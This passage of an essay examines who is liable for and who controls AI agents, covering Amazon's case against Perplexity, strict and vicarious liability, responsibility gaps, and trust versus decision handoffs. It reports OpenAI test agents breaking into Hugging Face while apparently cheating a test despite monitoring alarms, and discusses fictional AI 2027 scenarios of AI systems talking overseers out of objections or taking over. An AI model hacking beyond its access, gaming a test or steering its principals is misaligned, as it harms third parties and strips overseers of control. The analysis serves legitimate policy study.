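The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon wanted to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop using the Assistant in those accounts, though PPC Land reports that an appeals panel soon suspended the order. On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, set the order aside.

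Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so it mattered how the Assistant works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court accepted a description in which Perplexity's servers never access Amazon's directly.

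The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon. It held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal charges.

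In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, users' permission had not been enough. Power Ventures collected people's social media accounts in one place, and the Ninth Circuit found that it broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court in the Perplexity case distinguished *Power Ventures* because the users, not Perplexity, did the accessing. So a good deal may depend on whose computer an AI agent runs on. That seems a thin basis for deciding who is responsible for the agent, since a user who types "buy printer paper" has done the same thing whether the browser is on a laptop or in a data centre.

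The ruling also doesn't establish that the user controls what happens on the site. The court noted that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. A user who asks for cheap printer paper has decided to buy some, but Perplexity's servers may do nearly all of the choosing among forty brands. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider could become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, but that nobody yet knows how much is enough.

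The judges ruled narrowly. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. In a footnote, they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

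Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter a great deal if the disputed statement concerns how the Assistant works. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, whose users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to as customers.

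On the facts before the Ninth Circuit, an AI agent on the user's own computer shares the user's access under the hacking laws. But users can't pass on more access than they have, and Amazon argues that its customers agreed not to use AI agents on its site.

One of Amazon's complaints is that Muse doesn't identify itself. A landlord who negotiates with Ellis knows he is dealing with a representative, and can ask what Ellis may sign or insist on seeing the owner. A website can't do either if it can't tell an AI agent from its customer. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep shoppers on its own pages, and it objects that AI agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Still, a firm that receives an order has a fair interest in knowing whether a person has seen it.

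For the freight owner, this adds another party that can stop the system. If her two ports banned AI agents from their booking sites, the system might be unable to reserve any berths, whatever she, the deployer and the developer wanted. Muse's users learned of Amazon's decision when their shopping stopped.

### States and the armed groups they support

International lawyers face a similar problem when a state pays and arms a group that does its own fighting. They have to decide when the group's acts count as the state's. Two courts have set different thresholds for how closely the state has to direct the group's operations.

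In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for violations of humanitarian law by the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government with American money, weapons and training. The court found that the violations would count as acts of the United States only if it had *effective control* of the particular operations in which they took place. Even a decisive part in financing and organising the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations as a whole would not be enough. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, which included supporting the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

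The appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a lower threshold in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999). It had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia, because this affected whether the war counted as international. The chamber asked whether Yugoslavia had *overall control* of the forces, meaning that it funded and equipped them and also helped to organise, coordinate or plan their military actions. The state need not have ordered any particular attack. The judges did not want states to escape responsibility by working through others and leaving them some freedom. But they applied the overall control test only to organised groups. For a lone individual, they required specific instructions or public approval afterwards, which is close to ratification.

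In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of when a state is responsible for a group's acts, because it allowed too loose a connection between the state and the acts. Neither test has legal force in a freight company, but both can be applied to what its owner does. The last column of the table assumes that she employs Ellis instead of an AI system.

| What the owner does | Effective control of a particular lease | Overall control of the company's operations | Right of control over Ellis |
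|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal, pays for everything and reads a summary | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Also helps to plan ports and routes each quarter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also directs the negotiation of that lease | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An owner who only sets a goal would probably fail both international tests, because paying for a system and telling it to make the company grow involves less control than helping to plan its operations. She would pass agency law's test, which depends on what she is entitled to do. But in *Nicaragua*, the court accepted that the contras' dependence on American support gave the United States a potential for control, and still wanted evidence that it had used that potential.

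The freight system depends on its owner even more than the contras depended on the United States, since its only money and accounts are those she provides. International law has a separate rule for a group so completely dependent on a state that it is merely the state's instrument, and American law also describes software as an instrument. But the contras' dependence mattered because a government that can cut off supplies can make demands, and the freight owner has made one demand in three years. If she helped plan each quarter which ports the company would serve, she would move to the second row of the table, even if she read none of the leases.

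## Liability for AI agents that nobody was controlling

An owner who helps plan her company's ports every quarter has more control over the company than one who only reads a monthly summary. But if the company's AI system injures a stranger, the damages may be the same in both cases. Courts have long made people pay for harm they did not want and could not have prevented, so losing a lawsuit is poor evidence of control.

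### Liability without control

In 2008 Ahmed Mohamud stopped at a petrol station in Birmingham and asked whether the staff could print some documents for him. Amjid Khan, the attendant, swore at him, followed him to his car and beat him. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that Khan's employer, the supermarket chain Morrisons, was liable, even though it gained nothing from the attack and Khan's supervisor had told him to stop. The judges found that the attack was closely enough connected with Khan's job, which was to deal with customers.

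Employers are *vicariously liable* for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer has been. An employer's right to control a worker helps determine whether the worker counts as an employee, but the employer can be liable even if it could not have used that right at the time. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, creates a risk by sending people out to do it, and can insure against that risk.

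If Ellis, the human manager, knocks down a cyclist on his way to meet a landlord, the freight company pays. An AI system is not an employee, so the company is not vicariously liable for what the system does. The company could still be vicariously liable for a dispatcher who carelessly ignored a warning about the system.

*Strict liability* can make someone liable for harm even if they did nothing wrong. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because someone who brings onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at their own risk.

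English law treats dangerous animals in much the same way. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the damage it does, no matter how strong the cage was. If the tiger escapes, its last keeper has lost control of it but remains its keeper, and so remains liable, until someone else takes it on.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a similar law for AI agents because releasing one may be like letting a wild animal loose. But it notes that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, so its user could not have known that it would. Under the Animals Act, a dog's keeper is usually liable only if they knew the dog was unusually dangerous, but a tiger's keeper can be liable even if the tiger had always been gentle, because the Act classifies the whole species as dangerous. Lawmakers could likewise classify AI agents by what they can do, such as moving large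 sums of money, regardless of how each one has behaved.

Strict liability can also affect decisions that a rule based on carelessness leaves alone. Suppose that, even with every sensible precaution, the freight system earns the company $100,000 a year more than human staff would and does $130,000 of harm to other people. If the company pays only when it is careless, it will keep using the system, although the losses exceed the gains. If it has to pay for all the harm, it will go back to human staff or wait for a safer system. The owner couldn't have prevented any particular accident, but she did control whether the system ran at all. (The same rule could discourage a system that does more good than harm, if most of the good goes to customers who don't pay for it.)

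### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society have used animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. They drew on medieval English law, which distinguished between safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves (Farrar, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, 2026). Weinstock gives most of the examples below in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

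| | Domesticated | Not domesticated |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | *Pomeranian*: an airline's chatbot | *Fox*: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | *Pit bull*: a military AI system, or a self-driving car | *Wolf*: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner |

Weinstock would prefer to domesticate both the more and the less dangerous AI systems, rather than kill one kind and tolerate the other, as medieval communities did with wolves and foxes. Owners would compensate anyone their systems harm, as dog owners do, and owners of more dangerous systems would also face closer regulation, as pit bull owners do. A bank's website could turn away any agent that carries no identification of its owner, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. He also thinks it is worth considering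 in advance whether some AI systems should have a legal form like a corporation's, so that people could sue them.

An agent can end up without an owner in several ways. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another until nobody can trace an action back to a person. He also describes agents that somebody started and then forgot, which he compares to stray dogs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents whose principals have died. It proposes keeping a named human attached to each agent, much as laws against abandoning animals are meant to ensure that every dog has an owner.

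Weinstock mentions the 1217 Charter of the Forest as a model of a comprehensive system. One of its rules required people who kept dogs in the royal forests to cut three claws from a forefoot, to make it harder for the dogs to chase deer. Owners who didn't were fined for leaving the dog able to do harm, and nobody had to prove that it had chased anything. A modern equivalent might fine a company for giving an AI agent access to accounts that the agent doesn't need.

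I think "domesticated" should be split into whether a system has an owner and whether anyone controls it. Weinstock describes it as a system's relationship to a responsible party, or how far someone can control the system. But a pit bull that slips its lead has an owner and is under nobody's control. Farrar treats a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario because the agents surprised their creators, yet within days everyone knew whose agents they were. They were more like a tiger that had escaped from a zoo. Separating ownership from control would give eight classes instead of four, which would be harder to remember, but a victim could then tell whether there was anybody to sue.

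### The plea that the AI system acted alone

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. As the tribunal paraphrased it, Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

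Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024, rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including fees. He held that an airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Rivers did not need to find that anyone at Air Canada had controlled the chatbot's answer, which probably nobody there had seen. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

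In June 2026 a German court ruled similarly on Google's AI-written search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that it rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes. I agree that companies should pay in such cases, but giving AI full legal agency could help them avoid paying, because a company can sometimes disown a legal agent's unauthorised acts but not what a tool does.

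California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, found no case of this defence succeeding, so the law was a precaution. Business groups objected that the bill might also stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text still allows defendants to present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

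Suppose the freight system schedules a driver for a 20-hour shift, and he falls asleep and hits a cyclist in Sacramento. The company can't defend itself by saying that the system drew up the schedule on its own. It can argue that the driver was drunk and would have crashed anyway (causation), that the system had kept to legal hours in two years of tests (foreseeability), or that the cyclist had no lights (the fault of others). The cyclist still has to prove every element of the claim, including, in a negligence claim, that the company was careless.

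A company is not allowed to argue that the system acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have expected what the system did. Both arguments may rest on the same evidence, but this foreseeability defence excuses the company only if a careful company would also have been surprised. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the difficult cases as ones where the user did not fully choose the path to the harm and the developer did not specifically foresee it. The defence should weaken over time, because each widely reported accident makes the next one of its kind easier to foresee.

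The European Union has tied liability more directly to a kind of control. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control.

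The directive defines this control to include the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. The manufacturer doesn't have to have known about the problem or used that ability. If a self-driving van starts driving dangerously in 2028 because of something it learned, and its maker could have sent a correction, the maker can't avoid liability by showing that the van was safe when it left the factory. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product causes.

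The manufacturer's control, like the right of control in agency law, is a power that may go unused, so a manufacturer can have it without having determined what happened. The directive also wouldn't help the freight company with a bad lease, because only individuals can claim. They can claim only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work at all.

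### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Between July 10 and 13, about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, and took files. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. According to Farrar, the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline assembled from published accounts. On May 26, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet in ways the rules did not allow. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff advised that the test need not stop. After a more serious alarm on July 5, OpenAI made some fixes and restarted the work on July 7, three days before the break-in began.

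Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found and stopped the last running copy on July 29.

Nguyen and colleagues think that words like "rogue" help OpenAI prepare its defence, and see no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents. The dates support them on whether OpenAI could stop the agents, because it could have left the test off on July 7. But their claim that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions seems too strong, since nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents should enter Hugging Face. The company could apparently stop its agents but was not directing them, which is roughly Costa's position with her switch,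 and that may be enough to make it liable.

| Legal theory | How it would reach OpenAI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | OpenAI's agents entered without permission | Someone must have intended the access |
| Negligence | It carried on after three warnings in six weeks | Hugging Face would have to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in, and American courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss |
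| Vicarious liability | Its staff let the test continue | An employee must have been at fault, and an AI agent isn't an employee |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Like the tiger's keeper, it kept something that escaped | A court would have to class the test as abnormally dangerous, and the traditional rule is about physical harm |
| Product liability | It made the models | Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product, and the rule usually excludes purely financial loss |

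The hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity. By the court's reasoning in that case, OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face because it was using the agents. But the statute covers only intentional access, so a case would be hard to win if nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though the law doesn't require malice. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others.

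Negligence looks more promising because the claim would depend on what OpenAI's staff did after each warning, not on what the agents intended. If California law applied, AB 316 would also bar OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense. After the alarm on July 5, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, though it might reply that nothing had suggested an attack on another company. It might also argue that Hugging Face's own security was poor.

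Responsibility for this incident is easier to assign than in most cases because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. If a freight company's rented AI system had broken into a competitor's computers, the freight company's owner, the software supplier and the model's developer could each have blamed the other two.

Several authorities are investigating, including the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorney general of California. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of the most powerful models, has also opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta report that the office found OpenAI's account of the incident insufficient, although it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident.

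### Washington's reliance on lawsuits

The US administration wants to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. In a television interview that month, he refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*) and called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, a White House task force on AI warned that it would not tolerate late disclosure of incidents or a failure to take responsibility.

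This policy depends on existing law holding the companies liable, which is far from certain. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports legal experts' view that the law may be too weak and that there are few precedents for dividing responsibility between a developer and a user. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, without anyone being liable.

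Two proposals in Congress would fill this gap in different ways. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc says a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Under her draft, Hugging Face would not need the evidence about ignored warnings.

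In November the task force also recommended some leniency, but accounts conflict over whom it would protect. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and says the aim is to protect companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the leniency would protect AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. The first account fits better with Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026), which reports that the task force had been discussing how to get critical industries to report such attacks. If the second is right, the administration would be weakening one of the threats it relies on. In either case, the recommendation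 concerns regulators' penalties, and a victim could still sue.

### The responsibility gap

People want to know who is to blame as well as who pays damages. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines may leave nobody to blame. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so he concluded that neither can fairly be held responsible, and that the machine can't be either. Matthias thought that society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he didn't consider the second option realistic.

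Matthias meant his argument to cover legal liability as well as moral responsibility. It fails for legal liability, because a tiger's keeper has to pay for the harm the tiger does even if the keeper could not have predicted it. The moral argument is harder to answer, since few people would blame a careful keeper whose tiger escaped in an earthquake.

One reply is that people can sometimes predict that a kind of act will happen even when they can't predict the particular act. Suppose one in 5,000 of the freight system's contracts seriously harms an outsider, and nobody can tell which. At 300 contracts a month, the chance of at least one such harm in three years is about 88%. If the owner knows the rate, she can foresee the harm and decide whether to accept the risk, so she is responsible for running it. This argument doesn't help when nobody knows the rate or had imagined that kind of harm,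 although someone who deploys a system knowing how little they understand it has chosen to run that risk too.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias had treated several problems as one. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain what happened, who must account to the public, or who had a duty to prevent the harm. These problems need different remedies. A complete log might let the freight owner explain why her system dropped a town, but it wouldn't make her culpable. Baum and colleagues' strict moral answerability, the duty to explain and justify even without fault, fits this case well because it gives the townspeople someone to question without implying that she chose to abandon them.

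Perhaps some gaps should also stay open. If everyone took proper care and a harm still occurred, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people will still want to punish someone and could therefore pick a scapegoat.

### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish found a similar pattern in accidents that involved automation. She argues that the nearest human operator, even one who had little control, can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

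One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases, early accounts stressed human error.

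Elish chose her cases as cautionary tales, so they can't show how often this happens, and the operators did make serious mistakes. But there is at least one clear later example. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had not been watching the road and could probably have braked in time, so she had some control. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car drive itself for hours, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

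The freight owner could create such a job without meaning to. Suppose she pays an accountant to spend one eight-hour day a month approving the system's 300 contracts, which gives him 96 seconds for each. If one turns out to be ruinous, his signature will be on it, and people could easily say he should have noticed. He had the formal right to refuse the contract, but nobody reading that fast could have used that right well.

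In the Hugging Face incident, blame fell on the software rather than a human operator. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) is a typical headline from the early coverage. Perhaps there was no obvious operator to blame because no one had been approving the agents' steps. As companies remove people from the process, the pattern Elish describes may therefore become less common, and blaming the AI may become more common.

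### Delegation as a way to avoid blame

Some people delegate because it shifts the blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people into groups of four to divide 20 points. A fair split gave everyone five points. An unfair split gave nine each to the first person and a second person, and one each to the remaining two. The first person could choose the split or delegate the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the remaining two, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

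The losers mostly punished whoever had made the final decision. A chooser who picked the unfair split was punished much more heavily than one who delegated and got the same result. Choosers seem to have expected this, since more than half delegated when the losers could punish, and only about one in six did when they couldn't.

Bartling and Fischbacher found they could predict punishment fairly well from how much each person's decision had raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose everyone expects a 40% chance of the unfair split at the start, and half of all delegates choose it. A chooser who delegates raises the chance from 40% to 50%, and a delegate who then picks the unfair split raises it from 50% to 100%. On this measure, the delegate bears five times as much responsibility as the chooser. If the chooser knew the delegate was certain to be greedy, the chooser would bear nearly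 all of the responsibility. The same would be true of an owner who knew exactly what her AI system would do.

The delegate in this experiment was a person who could be blamed and lose points for it. An AI system can't lose anything this way, so the blame might return to its user. But in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues found that people also behaved worse when they delegated to software.

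The participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. In one study of about 600 people, some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it, which they instructed by writing explicit rules, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
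|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By writing rules for a program | About 75% |
| By choosing example data | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 12–16% |

To cheat with a rule, participants had to write down that a three should become a six, whereas with the dial they only had to ask for profit. This probably made lying more comfortable, though the sums were small and participants may have taken a dial marked "profit" as an invitation to cheat. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to AI models and to human agents. When told to cheat fully, the models complied much more often than the humans did.

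The people who turned the dial to maximum profit had a lot of control over the result, even though they never explicitly told the program to lie. It would have reported the rolls honestly if they had asked for accuracy. If courts excused owners for anything they had not specifically ordered, owners would have a reason to keep their instructions vague. Under such a rule, if the freight owner suspected that her system met its delivery times by keeping drivers on the road too long, she would be safer asking only for growth and never looking at the schedules.

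## When control passes from the principal to the AI system

An owner who asks her AI system only for growth and never looks at the drivers' schedules is letting the system decide how long the drivers work. She could still change the schedules, so it would be hasty to say that the system controls her company, but it would be almost as odd to say that she does. Writers on advanced AI have identified at least two things that can pass from people to AI systems in such a case, sometimes one without the other.

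### Trust and decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, posted it as a draft for comment. A *trust handoff* has happened once AI systems could defeat their principals if they tried, so the principals are relying on them not to try. A *decision handoff* has happened once AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still approves each one.

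Trust handoffs and decision handoffs both come in small and large versions. In Kokotajlo's small example of a trust handoff, a programmer has Claude Code write most of a program. Claude could hide security weaknesses that the programmer would never find, but it probably wouldn't. In the small decision handoff, the programmer stops choosing how to organise the program and accepts each suggestion with a keystroke, unless they can see within two seconds that it is absurd.

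The large-scale examples come from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. By September 2027 in that story, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 work for a leading AI company. They help run its network security and are designing their own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, the company is doomed, and perhaps the world is too. In one of the story's two endings, set in July 2028, a system called Safer-4 obeys a committee of people but makes nearly all the important decisions, including the terms of a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee doesn't object. Whenever it did in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee came to agree.

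Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or ban a new religion should study the vizier's mind.

A vizier could make every decision and still be unable to seize the throne if the army and treasury answered to people who would stop him. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine equally good safeguards for AI systems that run a whole society. Such safeguards are easier to imagine for a freight company. An AI system could choose every load and warehouse for years, while the bank refused large payments without the owner's code and the owner's accountant received a log that the system couldn't edit.

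People often trust an agent with the power to harm them without letting it make their decisions. A king's bodyguard could kill him but has no say in his taxes. If the freight system held the only administrator's account, it could lock the owner out of her company, yet it might still follow her wishes about every route. There can be good reasons to give an agent this trust but not the decisions. Kokotajlo imagines a charity's board choosing a director. A candidate may be honest and certain to leave if asked, but have different ideas about what the charity is for. The board could safely trust this candidate but would be unwise to let them decide everything. It is harder to hand over decisions without also giving trust, because a hospital that lets an AI system decide on its patients' care also gives it the means to kill them.

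A trust handoff can happen without anyone doing anything that looks like one. Suppose the developer replaces the freight system's model overnight with one that could get around the safeguards that held its predecessor. The next morning, the new model signs the same kinds of contracts. Only its capabilities have changed, and that change leaves no trace until the model uses them. In the *AI 2027* ending where AI systems take over, the point of no return comes around September 2027, but politicians and chief executives go on arguing and giving orders for several months afterwards, and the systems obey.

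A decision handoff leaves more evidence, but it builds up slowly and the approval process stays the same. The owner receives her summary in the thirty-sixth month just as she did in the first. Good results also discourage her from looking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in a whole economy, where people could grow richer while losing influence over economic decisions, and the prosperity would hide the loss.

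### Three tests

As the vizier suggests, one way to tell whether decisions have passed to an AI system is to see whether its aims predict events better than the owner's do. Suppose a competitor wants to know what the freight company will do next year and can learn either the owner's aims or the system's. Either would help predict whether the company will pay its debts, because both aim to keep it solvent. But the system's aims would better predict which ports the company will serve, because the owner never had a view about ports.

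This test, which compares how well each party's aims predict the outcome, is easy to misread when the owner and the system mostly agree. If they would make the same choice in 95 of 100 decisions and the system always gets its way, the system's aims predict all 100 outcomes and the owner's predict 95. The difference looks small even though the system decides everything, because only the five disagreements show who is in control. The test is also only useful for decisions the owner cares about. A chauffeur's plans predict the next turn better than his passenger's wishes do, but the passenger loses nothing by that.

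A second test is whether the owner could dismiss or overrule the system and have that decision take effect. The freight owner can switch it off, and it would probably stop. But if nobody on her staff can still price a load, dismissing it means closing the business. She can overrule the system on a lease it has not yet signed, but a signed lease binds her. So she passes this test for next year's warehouses but fails it for the two ports.

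The remaining test is whether a change in her wishes would change the outcome. Suppose she starts to care about the regional towns again. She must notice that the company's course conflicts with this and tell the system, the system must act on it, and it must still be possible to change course. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, her new wish changes the outcome only about 41% of the time. In her case, the first step could easily fail because a two-page summary may not mention the towns, and the last is even more likely to fail because the leases run for a decade.

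Principals can also lose control when an AI system talks them out of their wishes. Safer-4's committee had many objections but dropped each one after talking with Safer-4. If Safer-4's explanations were correct, it advised the committee very well, but if they were merely persuasive, the committee's wishes never affected anything, even though Safer-4 listened to every one. An onlooker would have trouble telling which happened, because the committee ends up content either way.

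The tests can give different results. Suppose an owner called Gale has a system that follows all her instructions, even about individual routes, and also holds the only keys to the company's accounts.

| | Do the AI system's (or vizier's) aims predict events better? | Would a dismissal take effect? | Would a change of wishes change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight owner, on solvency | About equally well | Yes, if her staff can run the company | Yes |
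| Freight owner, on the two ports | Yes | The system would stop, but the leases would remain | Hardly, until the leases end |
| Child king | Yes | Yes, while his guards obey him | Yes, if he insists |
| Gale | No | Only if the system allows it | Yes, unless she wishes to replace the system |

Judged by prediction alone, the king has lost control of his kingdom because he has handed over its decisions, while Gale still controls her company because she has not. Judged by the power of dismissal, the king is still in control and Gale is not, because she has handed over her trust and he has kept his.

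The test about wishes comes closest to defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that test, both the king and Gale have control for now. The king may not keep it for long if he never learns enough to want anything different. Gale's position is more comfortable but more fragile. The only wish she can't count on getting is the one that protects all the others. If her system is loyal, she may run her company happily until she retires, but if it isn't, she can't correct the mistake.

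### Objections to the distinction

One reader of Kokotajlo's post found the distinction between handing over trust and handing over decisions almost useless until the end. There, Kokotajlo predicts that most people in charge of powerful AI will hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. Kokotajlo accepted the point and gave another reason for the terms. If someone warns that a plan hands power to AI systems as soon as possible, its defenders can reply that people will still make all the important decisions. That reply addresses a worry about decisions but not one about trust, and without separate terms the two sides misunderstand each other.

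A more serious complaint was that the terms turn a matter of degree into an event. Kokotajlo had already said that both handoffs are spectra and that treating them as events just makes them easier to discuss, but the critic didn't think that was enough. The mildest end of the post's trust spectrum is a world in which many AI models from different companies watch one another, so that people lose only if all of them collude. Elsewhere, however, the post describes AI systems watching one another as a way *never* to hand over trust. Without a defined threshold, nobody can show that a forecast of a trust handoff in a particular year was wrong. People can also defend the weak claim that the systems in an automated economy could overthrow us if every one of them joined in, then act as though they had established the strong claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable. Kokotajlo denied that the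 concepts are unfalsifiable but agreed that they would be better if they were easier to measure.

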